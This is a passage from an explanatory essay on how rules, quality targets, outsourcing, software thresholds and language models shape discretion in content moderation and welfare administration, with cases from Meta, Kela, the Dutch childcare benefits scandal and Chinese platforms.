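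Reviewers therefore needed a way to tell dehumanising language from degrading language, and Facebook gave them a grammatical test. A comparison with filth or disease broke the rules if it was phrased as a noun. According to ProPublica, users could call migrants "filthy" but not "filth". Digital Trends' *Facebook’s secretive censorship guidelines allegedly leaked in report* describes an earlier leak, to the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung in December 2016, of rules that allowed "migrants are dirty" but not "migrants are dirt".

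This distinction makes some sense, because calling people dirt equates them with a substance, while calling them dirty still describes them as people. The test is also quick, because the reviewer does not need to know who wrote the post or why. Two reviewers in different countries should give the same answer, and an auditor can check it in seconds.

But the test leaves out most of what helps a reader judge how hateful a post is. Under the leaked rules, a landlord could have written "migrants are dirty and should stay out of our town", because the rules treated the adjective as only degrading and allowed calls for exclusion. A refugee who wrote bitterly that "to these people, migrants are dirt" would have used the forbidden noun, and a reviewer would have needed some other exception to keep her post up.

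Other rules were just as consistent and even odder. One Facebook training slide asked reviewers which group the rules protected: female drivers, black children or white men. The answer was white men, because race and sex were both protected traits, whereas age and driving were not. Facebook later extended protection to women drivers. Guy Rosen, a senior product manager, told Vice that each such exception makes the rules fit unusual cases better but may lead reviewers to make more mistakes.

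Facebook still used discretion, but kept most of it at higher levels of the organisation. When a difficult post reached a specialist team and no rule fitted, the team could decide according to the "spirit of the policy". Ordinary reviewers could not exempt posts that broke a written rule. But ProPublica, citing the Wall Street Journal, also reported that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had ordered an exemption for posts by Donald Trump that broke the rule against calls for exclusion by proposing a ban on Muslim immigration.

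Meta, formerly Facebook, has since dropped the distinction between noun and adjective. As of late November 2026, its *Hateful Conduct* policy has two tiers. Tier 1 covers the most severe attacks, such as comparing people to insects or calling them murderers, and protects immigrants as well as groups defined by race, religion and similar traits. Tier 2 covers insults and calls for exclusion, but does not protect people on the basis of immigration status.

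An earlier version of the policy listed filth in Tier 1, with dirt and bad hygiene among its examples, so both sentences about migrants would probably have broken it. Meta rewrote the policy on 7 January 2025 (Matti Schneider, *Meta removes many hate speech protections*, 2025). It removed filth from Tier 1 and put allegations of "dirtiness" in Tier 2. On a plain reading, the policy now lets users call migrants either "dirty" or "dirt".

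Reviewers must now decide whether an insult is about someone's immigration status or their ethnicity, and many posts are about both. Training material obtained for The Intercept's *Leaked Meta Rules* (2025) marked "Mexican immigrants are trash!" as allowed and "Hispanics are as dirty as the ground we walk on" as a violation. Under its published policy, Meta also sometimes treats a word as a proxy for a protected trait, depending on "local nuance". This standard could bring an insult to "migrants" back under Tier 2 in a country where everyone understands the word to mean one ethnic group.

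The Oversight Board and Meta have continued to disagree about posts about immigration. In *Multiple Case Decision*, which covered two such posts, a majority of the Board overturned Meta's decisions and asked the company to identify how the January 2025 changes might harm immigrants' rights. The Board overturned Meta again in September 2026, in *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views*, and found that a deepfake of a local politician was hate speech against refugees.

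### When more rules mean more choices

Facebook's rules were meant to settle each case through a series of simple questions, but reviewers still had to choose between rules. They had to record a reason for each deletion, and the reasons overlapped. One reviewer told Vice that he and his colleagues could argue for days about how to classify a post that insulted Ivanka Trump and used an antisemitic slur, even though they all agreed that it should be deleted. The choice mattered because reviewers had accuracy targets, and an auditor would mark a decision wrong if the reviewer's reason differed from the auditor's.

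Facebook also revised its hate speech training material more than 20 times in five months, sometimes several times within a few days. Reviewers constantly asked one another how they read the policy, much as staff at the French welfare office Dubois studied asked their colleagues what they would do.

Some of the guidance was wrong. According to NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, a New York Times investigation of 1,400 Facebook documents found that reviewers relied on scattered slides and spreadsheets, some of them out of date. Facebook had apparently told reviewers in India to flag criticism of religion as illegal, although Indian law did not prohibit it. In 2025 a Meta spokesman told The Intercept that the company had mislabelled an example in its new training material. A reviewer who noticed such a mistake had to choose between the example and the rule it was meant to illustrate.

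When more than one instruction could apply to a case, the reviewer has discretion in practice that nobody intended to grant. It is of little use to the reviewer or the user, because the reviewer can choose between the instructions but cannot consider the purpose of the policy. The reviewer's safest choice is the one the auditor is likely to make.

### Instructions for individual assessment in Finland

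The law often requires welfare agencies to consider each person's circumstances, and the agencies must explain to their staff how to do it. *Challenges for individual assessment in digitalised welfare administration* (Tuomola and Saikkonen, 2026) examines how Kela, Finland's national insurance institution, tried to write such instructions. Kela took over basic social assistance, the last-resort benefit, from municipal welfare offices in 2017. Its benefits officers work from digital applications and national guidelines, usually without meeting the applicant.

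Tuomola and Saikkonen focused on reductions, which penalise recipients who refuse work or training without a valid reason. Until February 2026, Kela could cut the benefit by up to 20%, or up to 40% for repeated refusals. The law allowed a reduction only if it did not endanger the minimum needed for a dignified life and was not otherwise unreasonable. A reduction could last no more than two months at a time.

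Researchers compared six versions of Kela's guidelines, issued between December 2017 and August 2023, with the statute and three government bills. They classified instructions as binding if they prescribed one course of action and non-binding if they used phrases such as "if needed". The law on reductions did not change during this period, so the revisions show how Kela's own approach changed.

In 2017 Kela told officers that a reduction "may be lower" if the full percentage was unreasonable, but did not explain what would make it unreasonable. In 2018 it added that the software would copy a reduced amount into later decisions by default, which was hard to reconcile with the two-month limit. In the 2021 version, Kela called for "especially careful overall consideration of each case", but defined neglect so broadly that almost any failure to act could count, while elsewhere asking officers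 to consider what the recipient could have done about it.

The August 2023 version of Kela's instructions required discretion more explicitly than earlier versions. But Kela removed the instructions about smaller reductions, and this suggested that the percentages were fixed. An officer who thought a 10% cut was fair therefore had less guidance that it was possible, even though the new version encouraged her more strongly to use discretion. The number of reductions rose significantly in 2023, and in practice Kela applied them at flat rates. Tuomola and Saikkonen concluded that discretion "may remain largely symbolic".

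The guidelines grew from 163 pages to 223 between the first and last versions, and Kela had updated them 288 times by July 2025, or nearly three times a month. Officers lacked training in social work and information about the applicant, and more text could not supply either. After a reform in 2022, officers had to consult social services before imposing a 40% reduction, but Kela still made the decision.

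Tuomola and Saikkonen studied documents and did not observe officers at work, so the flat rates could be due more to managers, training or software than to the guidelines. Still, the Finnish case illustrates the gap between formal and effective discretion. Kela's instruction to assess each person individually did not give officers the means to do so.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch officials treated a statute as leaving them no choice, although it could be read another way. Parents who used registered childcare could receive a benefit that covered much of the cost. The tax authority paid the benefit in advance, and parents had to pay the rest of the cost. If a parent could not prove that she had paid her full share, the authority set her benefit for the year at zero and demanded all the money back.

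Suppose a year of childcare cost 12,000 euros, of which the benefit covered 10,000, and a mother could prove she had paid 1,500 of the remaining 2,000. She had accounted for 11,500 euros, or about 96% of the cost. She would have had to repay about 417 euros if the authority had reduced her benefit in proportion, but under the all-or-nothing approach she had to repay all 10,000.

The authority based this approach on two statutes. The childcare act linked the benefit to the cost of the childcare, and the authority inferred that a parent who had not paid the whole cost was entitled to nothing. Under the general act on income-related benefits, a parent owed the amount of a recovery "in its entirety", which the authority took to mean that it had to reclaim everything. But the phrase can also mean that a parent must pay the full sum the authority decides to reclaim. Under that reading, the authority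 can choose how much to reclaim.

For years, the highest court for such disputes, the Administrative Jurisdiction Division of the Council of State, accepted the strict reading. On 23 October 2019 it ruled instead that the authority could set the benefit in proportion to the costs a parent had paid, and had to weigh the consequences for the parent before deciding how much to recover. Parliament had not changed the relevant wording, which had allowed this discretion all along.

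By then the demands had driven many families into serious debt. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry's report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, criticised the government, parliament and the administrative courts as well as the tax authority. The government resigned the following month. In a 2021 review of its own rulings, the Division acknowledged that it had kept to the strict interpretation for too long.

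The wording of the statutes was only one cause. The authority was also pursuing fraud aggressively, and it used nationality in selecting applications for checks. An individual caseworker could not easily have adopted the milder reading, because her employer and the highest Dutch administrative court had both rejected it. In practice, her discretion depended on an interpretation that only people above her could change. The court approved the strict reading until 2019, whereas in the Robodebt case the Australian tribunal repeatedly rejected income averaging.

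### Policies as prompts

Platforms can now include a written policy in a language model's prompt, the text that contains its instructions. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) compares this with the older method, in which people labelled thousands of posts according to the guidelines and engineers trained a classifier on the labels. When the policy changed, the old labels could be out of date. With a prompt, someone can edit a sentence and the model will apply the new version to the next post.

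When a model applies a platform's rules, whoever edits its prompt has considerable discretion. Policy staff know what a rule is for, but machine-learning engineers may know more about which phrasing works, and they can alter enforcement by rewording a rule in the prompt without changing the official policy. Palla and colleagues, who work at Spotify, recommend recording every change to the prompt and the reason for it. They also warn that staff may come to prefer rules that a model can apply easily over rules that suit the platform's users.

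One study tested how a policy's wording affects a model's accuracy, using 2,115 texts, mostly playlist requests, that moderators at a music platform had labelled. It reported results for six labels, including hate, self-harm and no violation. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, was given several versions of the same policy. The model was most accurate with the version that used bullet points and sections, and least accurate with a wordy version. However, adding new facts and examples improved average accuracy, so extra length reduced accuracy mainly when it added no information.

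Two versions, one with altered punctuation and one that was more concise, had average accuracies of 78.90% and 78.97%, yet they produced different decisions on some of the same requests. The choice between them would matter to a user whose request only one of them blocked, but a manager who looked only at the averages would miss this.

Newer models may be less sensitive to changes in policy text. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) found that 95–96% of a model's decisions stayed the same when they gave it more or less of a policy. Even so, a 4% change across the 10 million posts that Facebook's reviewers handled each week in 2018 would have affected 400,000 decisions a week.

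The researchers mainly wanted to know whether a model moderates better with written instructions or with examples of earlier decisions. They assembled 4,000 posts from Bluesky, a social network, in four groups of 1,000: random posts, posts that Bluesky had already labelled as harmful, similar posts that it had not labelled, and probably safe posts from verified organisations. Two of the researchers judged every post, and a third settled their disagreements. They considered 2.7% of the random posts and 34.6% of the similar but unlabelled posts harmful.

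In the instruction tests, the models received short definitions of the labels, either alone or with the reasons for the policy, detailed rules for applying it, or both. The full text was 3,014 words long. In the example tests, the models received ten earlier posts for each label and ten safe posts. The researchers chose these examples at random, for being typical of their label, or for resembling the post under review.

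The researchers scored the models by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a system finds most of the harmful posts and most of the posts it flags really are harmful. These are the scores on the random posts, with the full policy or with typical examples:

| System | Instructions | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.41 | 0.42 |

Bluesky's own system, which combines software and human moderators, scored 0.22. The random group contained only about 27 harmful posts. With full instructions, Gemini found about 18 of them and wrongly flagged about 15 safe ones, while Bluesky's system found about three and flagged no safe ones. With so few harmful posts, the 0.01 difference between Gemini's two scores is meaningless. But the two scores were also within 0.01 of each other in both groups with many harmful posts, so Gemini probably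 does perform about equally well in both cases.

The choice of method still affected which mistakes a model made. With examples, Gemma found 92% of the harmful posts in the random sample instead of 67%, but a larger share of its flags were wrong. Detailed rules instead roughly halved the share of posts that models flagged, compared with definitions alone. Examples that most resembled the post under review led models to flag too many posts as rude. With Gemini and GPT-5.6, examples also cost about three times as much as instructions.

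Even with the full policy, two models could disagree for much the same reason as Facebook's reviewers. When Gemma labelled a post rude and another model, Qwen 3.5, labelled it acceptable, Gemma more often cited the definition of rudeness and Qwen the exceptions. A model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer, but the pattern suggests that the policy supported both labels. Two of the researchers then judged which model had made the better decision in each disagreement, and they often disagreed with each other too.

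The study has important limits. Bluesky does not publish the rules its human moderators use, so the study used those of a company that supplies Bluesky's automated tools. None of the people who judged the posts was a professional moderator, and they saw each post without the surrounding conversation, which often determines whether a reply is rude.

Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, argue that accuracy is only part of the problem. In their view, moderators also govern a community when they discuss hard cases, hear appeals and revise the rules as its norms change. Volunteers who stop applying the rules may lose the knowledge they need to improve them, and may start wording them to suit the model. The company that built the model can also give its own instructions priority over the volunteers' prompt. Neumann and colleagues conclude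 that language models should only assist or supplement human decisions, because a model cannot take responsibility for a removal.

The argument is not based on new data, and it is stronger for some communities than for others. A small forum whose moderators argue about every removal has more discussion to lose than a large platform where a reviewer spends a few seconds matching posts to a list. Communities that write their own rules could also let a model handle obvious spam and keep the disputed posts for themselves. None of these studies has tested whether volunteers would then have more time to discuss hard cases or would gradually stop looking at the model's decisions.

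## How targets, supervision and outsourcing limit choice

A reviewer who applies a platform's rules also has to satisfy an employer who measures her work. She may be formally free to decide that a post is satire, but if an auditor disagrees with her too often, she may lose her bonus or her job. Employers also set targets for speed, and many platforms hire reviewers through outside firms, which separates them from the people who write the rules. These pressures can reduce reviewers' effective discretion even when the rules don't change. Welfare caseworkers face similar pressures, although their targets often measure something different.

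### How a quality score works

A quality score usually measures how often an auditor agrees with a reviewer. The auditor decides a sample of the reviewer's recent cases again, and any disagreement counts as the reviewer's error. The employer compares the agreement rate with a target, and the result may affect the reviewer's pay or whether she keeps her job.

Suppose the auditor samples 50 decisions a week and the target is 95%. The reviewer passes with 96% if he disagrees with two of them, but fails with 94% if he disagrees with three. One post that sensible people could disagree about may therefore decide the result. Even if she made 2,000 decisions that week, the 1,950 outside the sample do not affect her score.

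Luck matters a good deal with a sample this small. If the auditor would agree with exactly 95% of all a reviewer's decisions, the reviewer would still fail in about 46% of weeks, because a random sample of 50 will often include three or more disputed decisions. Even at 98% agreement, she would fail about one week in thirteen. To keep her job, she therefore has to aim well above the official target, which leaves her very little room to disagree with the auditor on principle.

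A moderator who is scored on whether an auditor agrees with her decisions can best protect her score by predicting the auditor's answer. Suppose she is 70% sure that a post is satire and should stay up, but she knows that this auditor tends to miss sarcasm and puts the chance that he would leave it up at only 40%. If the post is sampled for audit, she has a 60% chance of an error if she leaves it up and a 40% chance if she removes it, so removing it is better for her score even though she thinks the rules allow the post.

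For most posts, a reviewer's own answer will match the auditor's, so the score does little harm. It can also help catch careless or prejudiced reviewers, who might otherwise continue for months. But a high score shows only that the reviewer and auditor agreed. If both relied on the same mistaken training slide, the reviewer would get full marks. A reviewer in India who knew that the law allowed criticism of religion could even have scored worse than one who trusted Facebook's guidance.

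An employer could let reviewers mark a case as uncertain and leave those cases out of the score. Reviewers might then mark every hard case as uncertain, so the employer would probably have to limit how often they could do it.

### The price of a slow decision

A second target usually concerns speed, measured by average handling time, which is the average time a reviewer takes per decision. Suppose the target is 30 seconds, and a reviewer spends five minutes on a video because she wants to hear the whole speech. She is now four and a half minutes behind, and could catch up by spending 20 seconds instead of 30 on each of the next 27 posts. She still has the discretion to examine one post carefully, but doing so leaves less time for other users' posts.

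Blackwell (2025), in *Content Moderation Futures*, reports what 33 moderation professionals thought of such targets. Blackwell, who has worked for Meta and Twitter, held six online workshops in June and July 2022. The participants included product managers, data scientists, policy staff, academics and campaigners, and nine had been paid or volunteer moderators. They listed the obstacles to moderating well at scale, drew the path a moderation decision takes, and then redrew it as if money and technology were no constraint.

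They agreed that good moderation takes account of context, and several explained why reviewers often can't. Sarah Gilbert, a researcher and volunteer moderator, said that even with a solid policy, it is hard to decide correctly when so much context is missing and the reviewer has to decide quickly. The standard review tools may not display everything relevant, and a reviewer who looks for it risks missing her handling-time target.

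Jan Smole, who had worked on moderation at TikTok and Facebook, said that reviewers under this pressure "game the system" by cutting corners, which leads to mistakes. Sarah T. Roberts, who studies commercial moderation, also thought that productivity and accuracy targets encouraged shortcuts. The same shortcut can help a reviewer meet both targets. A reviewer who removes every post containing a certain slur, without checking who is using it or why, will work quickly and agree with any auditor who has the same habit.

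A reviewer's managers also have numbers to meet. One participant, a safety manager at the chat platform Discord, often heard from colleagues that "we basically only care about numbers" when she proposed better safety practices. Another said that a company can report how many posts it took down much more easily than how many problems it prevented. A department that reports takedowns therefore has little reason to value a reviewer who spends five minutes establishing that a video should stay up.

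Blackwell recruited partly from her own professional contacts, and most participants were Western, white and highly educated. Outsourced reviewers in low-wage countries were largely absent. The workshops are therefore better evidence of what people who design, manage and study moderation think is wrong with it than of how ordinary reviewers make decisions. They also took place before platforms made much use of language models, so participants' complaints about automation concern older classifiers.

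More time would help with missing context, but participants doubted that money would solve everything. Casey Fiesler, an academic and moderator, said that even if a platform could pay and train enough people to examine every post within seconds, it would still face conflicts of values. Matthew Katsaros, a former Facebook researcher, said that the company had spent billions and employed tens of thousands of people, but he was not sure the problem had improved.

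### Working for a contractor

Much of this work takes place outside the platforms' offices. *Inside content moderation* (Stenzel, Mosene and Efferenn) describes how companies outsource review to countries such as Kenya and the Philippines, while people in the Global North write most of the guidelines and build most of the algorithms. The platform sets the content rules, and the contractor hires, trains and disciplines the moderators.

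A contractor has its own reasons to discourage independent judgment. If its contract requires 95% accuracy, a cautious manager may ask his staff for 97%. He gains nothing by defending a reviewer who made an unusual but sensible decision, because the client measures how often reviewers agree with its own answers. He also knows that the client can end the contract. According to RMIT's *The Repost* (2026), Meta abruptly ended a major contract in February 2026, and more than 1,000 Kenyan annotators lost their jobs. They labelled data and did not review posts, but a contractor that supplies reviewers faces much the same risk.

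Outsourcing also puts more people between a reviewer's question and an answer. BuzzFeed News' *Newly Leaked Facebook Documents* describes this arrangement at Cognizant and Accenture, two of Facebook's contractors, in 2018 and 2019. Facebook's policy staff wrote the rules, other Facebook employees passed them on, and senior staff at the contractor explained them to the reviewers. Cognizant had a policy team of about six or seven people to interpret the rules. Reviewers started work after four weeks of training, then received regular updates as slideshows of 10 to 20 pages. The contractor sometimes misunderstood an update, and Facebook sometimes changed or withdrew one after issuing it.

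In June 2019, a photograph of a Salvadoran father and his small daughter, who had drowned while trying to enter the United States, spread across the internet within an hour. Facebook's policy required reviewers to mark images of violent death as disturbing, which put a blurred cover over them. The reviewers could not agree on whether an accidental drowning was a violent death. More than 24 hours after the photograph first appeared, Cognizant's leaders posted that it was, and that reviewers should mark the photograph as disturbing. The next morning they reversed an earlier exception for a famous photograph of a Syrian boy who had drowned in 2015.

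On that first day, every reviewer who saw the photograph had to decide for herself what "violent" meant. She would not have wanted this kind of discretion, because she could not ask the rule's writers what it was for, and she could lose two percentage points for a guess if an auditor later applied the new guidance to her old decision. Most of the public attention came during those hours, so the answer arrived too late for many of the people who saw the picture.

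Other updates made it unclear whether reviewers should use judgment at all. One reviewer described a post whose author was obviously selling marijuana but did not mention a sale. Under the written guidelines, the post stayed up. A later update required reviewers to delete such posts because of the "spirit of the policy". A reviewer who had followed the text was now considered too literal, but an auditor could mark her wrong if she put the spirit of the policy above the text in the next case.

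Faster communication would have shortened the confusion over the drowning photograph, but the underlying difficulty would have remained because, as Tarleton Gillespie told BuzzFeed News, the policies were not clear at the top either and users kept posting things nobody had expected. If he is right, reviewers were partly making policy, much like Lipsky's front-line workers, but without the authority or the time.

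One of Blackwell's participants called the same problem "the gap between policy and protocol". A policy sets out what the company considers harmful. To get consistent decisions from thousands of reviewers, someone has to turn the policy into a series of steps, which may not match its intention. Reviewers are best placed to notice a mismatch because they see the posts. But another participant said companies keep contractors "partitioned off somewhere else", and Roberts found on visits to outsourcing firms that reviewers did not seem free to speak openly, perhaps because of pressure from their managers. She also thought their work was so fragmented that they might not understand what the people designing their tools wanted to know.

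Roberts favoured ending outsourcing and paying reviewers a wage that matched the skill the job requires. But working directly for a platform does not guarantee independence. Anne Disabato, a former product manager at Facebook and Twitter, had worked on cases that foreign governments raised with her employer. Some governments asked for the removal of "fake accounts" that were really just critical of them, and company leaders sometimes told staff to comply. The staff had time and information and believed the accounts were genuine, but the leaders made the decision.

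### Caseworkers with contracts, and caseworkers with software

In employment services, targets can measure results instead of agreement. In 1998, Australia became the first country to contract out its entire public employment service. Providers competed for clients, and the government paid them for outcomes, such as getting someone into work, to influence what their caseworkers did. Considine, McGann and colleagues (2022), in *Can Robots Understand Welfare?*, compare this arrangement with two later ones, in which software supervises or replaces caseworkers.

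An outcome payment leaves a caseworker free to choose her methods, such as suggesting a course, telephoning an employer or helping with a CV, but it gives her a strong reason to favour clients who are easier to place. Suppose she has 40 hours. She could spend five hours on each of eight clients, giving each a 50% chance of a job, and expect four placements. Or she could spend all 40 hours on one client who has been out of work for years, and give him a 30% chance. If the provider gets the same payment for each placement, the second option would earn it less than a tenth as much on average. Researchers call concentrating on the easy clients "creaming" and neglecting the difficult ones "parking".

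The caseworker's position is nearly the reverse of a reviewer's. The reviewer cannot choose which posts to review, and her employer considers one answer correct for each. The caseworker has no set answer to reproduce, but she uses her freedom in the way that is rewarded.

Supervision by software also limits caseworkers' discretion. From 2003, caseworkers in Australia had to record every interaction with a client in a prescribed computer system, including whether the client was meeting the conditions for receiving benefits. Administrators can look at such records at any time. Considine and colleagues argue that caseworkers who know this keep more closely to the rules, because they can no longer make exceptions unnoticed. A profiling tool also estimated each client's risk of long-term unemployment, and this estimate largely determined how much support the client could get.

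Caseworkers could still correct some of the tool's mistakes. It relied on clients to disclose matters such as mental illness, addiction, violence at home or a criminal record, and many did not mention them at the first assessment. When these matters came up in later conversations, the caseworker could have the client moved to a higher level of support. Supervision made caseworkers' decisions more visible, but it did not stop them from learning information the software did not have.

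Australia then planned to remove the caseworker for most clients. In 2018 it began piloting an online service, which it intended to roll out from mid-2022 to everyone except people with the most complex barriers to work. Software would write each client's job plan from fixed rules. It would add demerit points if clients did not show that they had carried out their plans, and reaching certain thresholds would trigger a penalty.

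Full automation has advantages over both earlier arrangements. Nobody can park a client to improve a provider's figures, and no caseworker can penalise one man more harshly than another because she dislikes his manner. Clients also avoid travelling to appointments, some of which they find humiliating. But a client who did not disclose his depression on the form will not meet anyone who might notice it, so a wrong classification is more likely to last. Automation does not necessarily remove prejudice either. In Flanders, among jobseekers who went on to find work, a profiling model that used a proxy for ethnicity was more than twice as likely to wrongly label those born abroad as high-risk as those born in Belgium.

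Considine and colleagues most want a person to decide when a penalty is at stake. The law may excuse someone who missed an interview because of a personal crisis, and they ask whether a pet's death counts. It may not if he had only just got the animal, but it could well count if he lives alone and the dog had kept him company for ten years. A caseworker can find this out by asking. Considine and colleagues acknowledge that real caseworkers are often indifferent or punitive, and one with an outcome target may have little reason to ask.

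Their paper is conceptual, so it does not measure how often each arrangement goes wrong, but it helps explain why "less discretion" can mean quite different things. Outcome contracts mainly distort which clients get attention, and monitoring by software discourages exceptions. Automation goes further by removing the conversation in which a caseworker might discover that an exception was necessary.

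### Chinese platforms between the state and the market

A reviewer's position is harder still if the government can punish her employer for what she leaves up. China gives platforms "primary responsibility" for the content they host. A regulation that took effect in March 2020 bans content that endangers national security, smears national heroes or spreads rumours that disturb social order, among many other things. The authorities have censured or punished several platforms over posts about national heroes. Platforms have more protection against claims by private individuals. If someone complains that a post infringes his rights, the platform is generally not liable for damages as long as it acts promptly.

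A Chinese platform that wrongly removes a popular video loses some traffic, but one that leaves up a banned political post may face an official penalty. In the United States, by contrast, the law gives platforms broad protection from liability for what their users post, so a reviewer there answers for her mistakes mostly to her employer. Two studies based on access to large Chinese platforms suggest that reviewers there consider more than the risk of a penalty when deciding whether to remove doubtful content.

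In *Unpacking platform governance through meaningful human agency*, Zhao and Zhang (2025) used qualitative data to study how moderators at leading platforms make decisions. They applied grounded theory, developing their categories from the data instead of starting with a hypothesis. They concluded that moderators have "bounded discretion", meaning that moderators make real choices within limits that emerge from their dealings, often unspoken, with the other people and institutions involved. Moderators' inconsistencies then become part of how the platform is run, which makes its decisions even harder for outsiders to understand.

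The second study, *Human–algorithm interactions in platform governance* (Zhao and Zhang, 2026), is based on observation and staff interviews inside three "super platforms", companies that offer a wide range of services. Moderators there had to reconcile the state's priority of social and political security with the company's additional desire for traffic and revenue. Keeping a borderline post up helped the business but left the company less protected from the regulator.

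Software helped moderators serve both the government and the company. The platforms trained their algorithms to be too strict at the first screening, which satisfied the government's requirements. Moderators then reviewed the results more flexibly, with the company's commercial interests in mind. For instance, a filter might block every post that mentions a protest, and a moderator could restore the ones about a football team protesting against a penalty. The platforms used such corrections to adjust both the algorithms and the written guidelines, so a moderator's decision could also affect later cases.

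Zhao and Zhang attribute much of this to the software's affordances, meaning the actions it makes possible or easier. Some moderators were initially more cautious and others more commercial. Working with the algorithms nudged them towards a shared understanding of both demands, and repeated correction helped them find decisions that satisfied both.

This gives front-line workers more influence over software than Bovens and Zouridis expected, since the Dutch form processors could not correct the program at all. But Zhao and Zhang consider a decision more accurate when it fits the requirements of the government and the company. A user whose criticism of an official is removed might disagree that the decision was accurate. The three platforms also collaborated in the research, which gave the researchers unusually good access but may have made staff more careful about what they said.

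### When the staff change

Cutting staff can change who decides, even if the rules stay the same. Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and immediately dismissed half of its workforce, including nearly a third of the trust and safety team, which handled moderation. He also restored more than 6,000 banned accounts, as Blackwell recounts. This reversed, all at once, decisions that reviewers and their managers had made over several years.

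In August 2025, TikTok put hundreds of trust and safety jobs in Britain at risk. It planned to move work to other European offices and outside contractors, and to rely more on AI. The company called this a reorganisation to strengthen its global operations, and said automated systems already removed about 85% of the posts it took down for breaking its rules. The Communication Workers Union, which was organising the staff, said workers had long warned against replacing moderators with immature AI. It also objected that TikTok had announced the cuts just before a vote on union recognition.

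Under the plan, reviewers lose all discretion over decisions that software takes over. When work goes to a contractor, a different reviewer makes the decision, but has to meet the contract's targets and probably has less access to the policy team.

Meta has since replaced a large part of its human review with AI. In March, Meta (2026) announced in *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI* that over the next few years it would introduce more advanced AI systems wherever they consistently performed better than its current methods. The AI would take on repetitive reviews and areas such as scams and drug sales, where offenders keep changing tactics. Experts would design, train and evaluate the systems, and people would keep a key role in the riskiest decisions, such as appeals over disabled accounts and reports to the police.

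Meta supported the plan with results from early tests. The new systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams had, with over 60% fewer mistakes. They also found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. They worked in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas Meta had previously covered about 80 languages. These results mostly concern deception and solicitation, where a system that compares many small clues has an obvious advantage over a person looking at one post. They are weaker evidence of how well the systems would handle satire or news reporting.

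By June 2026, language models had replaced about half of Meta's requests for human review, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which summarises a Financial Times report. Meta planned to raise the share above 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026) gives 90% as the target for review tasks in general, but heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* also limits it to certain types of content. The figure is a share of tasks, and the share of staff who lose their jobs could be quite different.

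The Financial Times reported that the change should save Meta billions of dollars a year. Meta disputed that cost was the reason and pointed to quality. In its tests, the models made 13% fewer mistakes than people when enforcing its policies and found 10% more of the actual violations. This was a broader claim than Meta made in 2025, when it said only that language models were beginning to outperform people in "select policy areas", as WBHM's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* reported.

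Some employees described the results very differently. One told the Financial Times that the models still removed or hid harmless posts, and that there was too little oversight for such a fast change. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) summarises a Guardian report in which other employees, speaking in November, said that the systems had trouble with nuance, especially in languages other than English, and that some teams had shrunk to two-thirds or half of their former size. Meta replied by repeating the 13% and 10% figures and saying that users could appeal.

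Meta and its employees could both be right, because Meta's figures are averages. Suppose reviewers get 10% of decisions wrong in every language, while models get 8% wrong in the languages that account for nine-tenths of decisions and 15% wrong in the rest. Switching from reviewers to models would reduce the overall error rate from 10% to 8.7%, which is 13% fewer mistakes, but raise it by half for users of the smaller languages. Error rates for each language and type of rule would show whether something like this has happened. The employees' accounts cannot show this, because people who contact a newspaper are not a random sample of Meta's staff.

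How Meta defines a mistake also matters. The Decoder reports that the models learned from past decisions by human reviewers. Those reviewers had accuracy targets, and some had presumably learned to give the answer they expected an auditor to give. A model trained on their decisions may reproduce that habit, and it will score well for doing so if the test also uses auditors' answers as the standard.

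Meta's plan leaves the hardest decisions to people, but this requires someone to recognise that a case is hard and send it to a person with the time and authority to deal with it. The video of the Pakistani parliamentary speech stayed up because specialists examined all ten minutes of it. One employee told the Guardian that it had become much harder to reach anyone who could help with a nuanced case, even for users who knew someone at Meta. Another had repeatedly tried to contact certain teams about a problem and found that Meta had disbanded them.

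## How screens, scores and defaults steer decisions

When people are meant to keep the hardest decisions, software often picks those decisions out by comparing a score with a threshold that someone has entered in its settings. Other settings determine what the person sees on the screen, which outcome is already selected, and how much work it takes to choose another. The content rules or the statute may not cover any of this, and the people who choose the settings may not think of themselves as making policy.

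### Which cases reach a person

A platform's classifier typically gives each post a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to break a rule. The platform can set two thresholds, so that software removes posts above the upper one, leaves up posts below the lower one, and sends the rest to reviewers to decide.

In an invented example, users of a platform publish 1,000,000 posts a day. Its lower threshold is 0.60 and its upper threshold is 0.95. Someone then lowers the upper threshold to 0.85, which affects 8,000 posts:

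| | Upper threshold 0.95 | Upper threshold 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| Removed by software | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Decided by reviewers | 18,000 | 10,000 |
| Left up without review | 980,000 | 980,000 |

Reviewers now decide 44% fewer cases and software removes five times as many posts, although the content rules have not changed. If reviewers would have kept one in five of the 8,000 additional posts that software now removes each day, the platform is removing 1,600 posts a day that a person would have left up. The people who posted them can get a human review only by appealing, if the platform allows it.

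Mihalache and Szostak (2025), in *Wellbeing-Centered UX*, point out that as automation takes the straightforward cases, reviewers mostly get "gray area" posts. A reviewer whose accuracy target stays at 95% may start to miss it, even if her judgment is as good as ever, because she and the auditor are more likely to disagree on these harder cases.

A manager might lower the threshold for automatic removal because his staff can review only 10,000 posts a day. He could reduce the number of posts needing review by the same amount if he instead raised the threshold below which posts stay up without review, so that 8,000 more fell under it. The reviewers' workload would be the same, but doubtful posts would stay up instead of coming down. A staffing problem can therefore change how much speech the platform allows.

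Meta moved towards leaving more posts up in January 2025. On the day it rewrote its hate speech rules, its policy chief, Joel Kaplan, announced that its systems would need much higher confidence before taking a post down. Automated scanning would focus on illegal and severe violations, such as terrorism and child exploitation, while for less severe violations Meta would wait for a user to report the post. Kaplan said one or two in every ten recent removals might have been mistakes.

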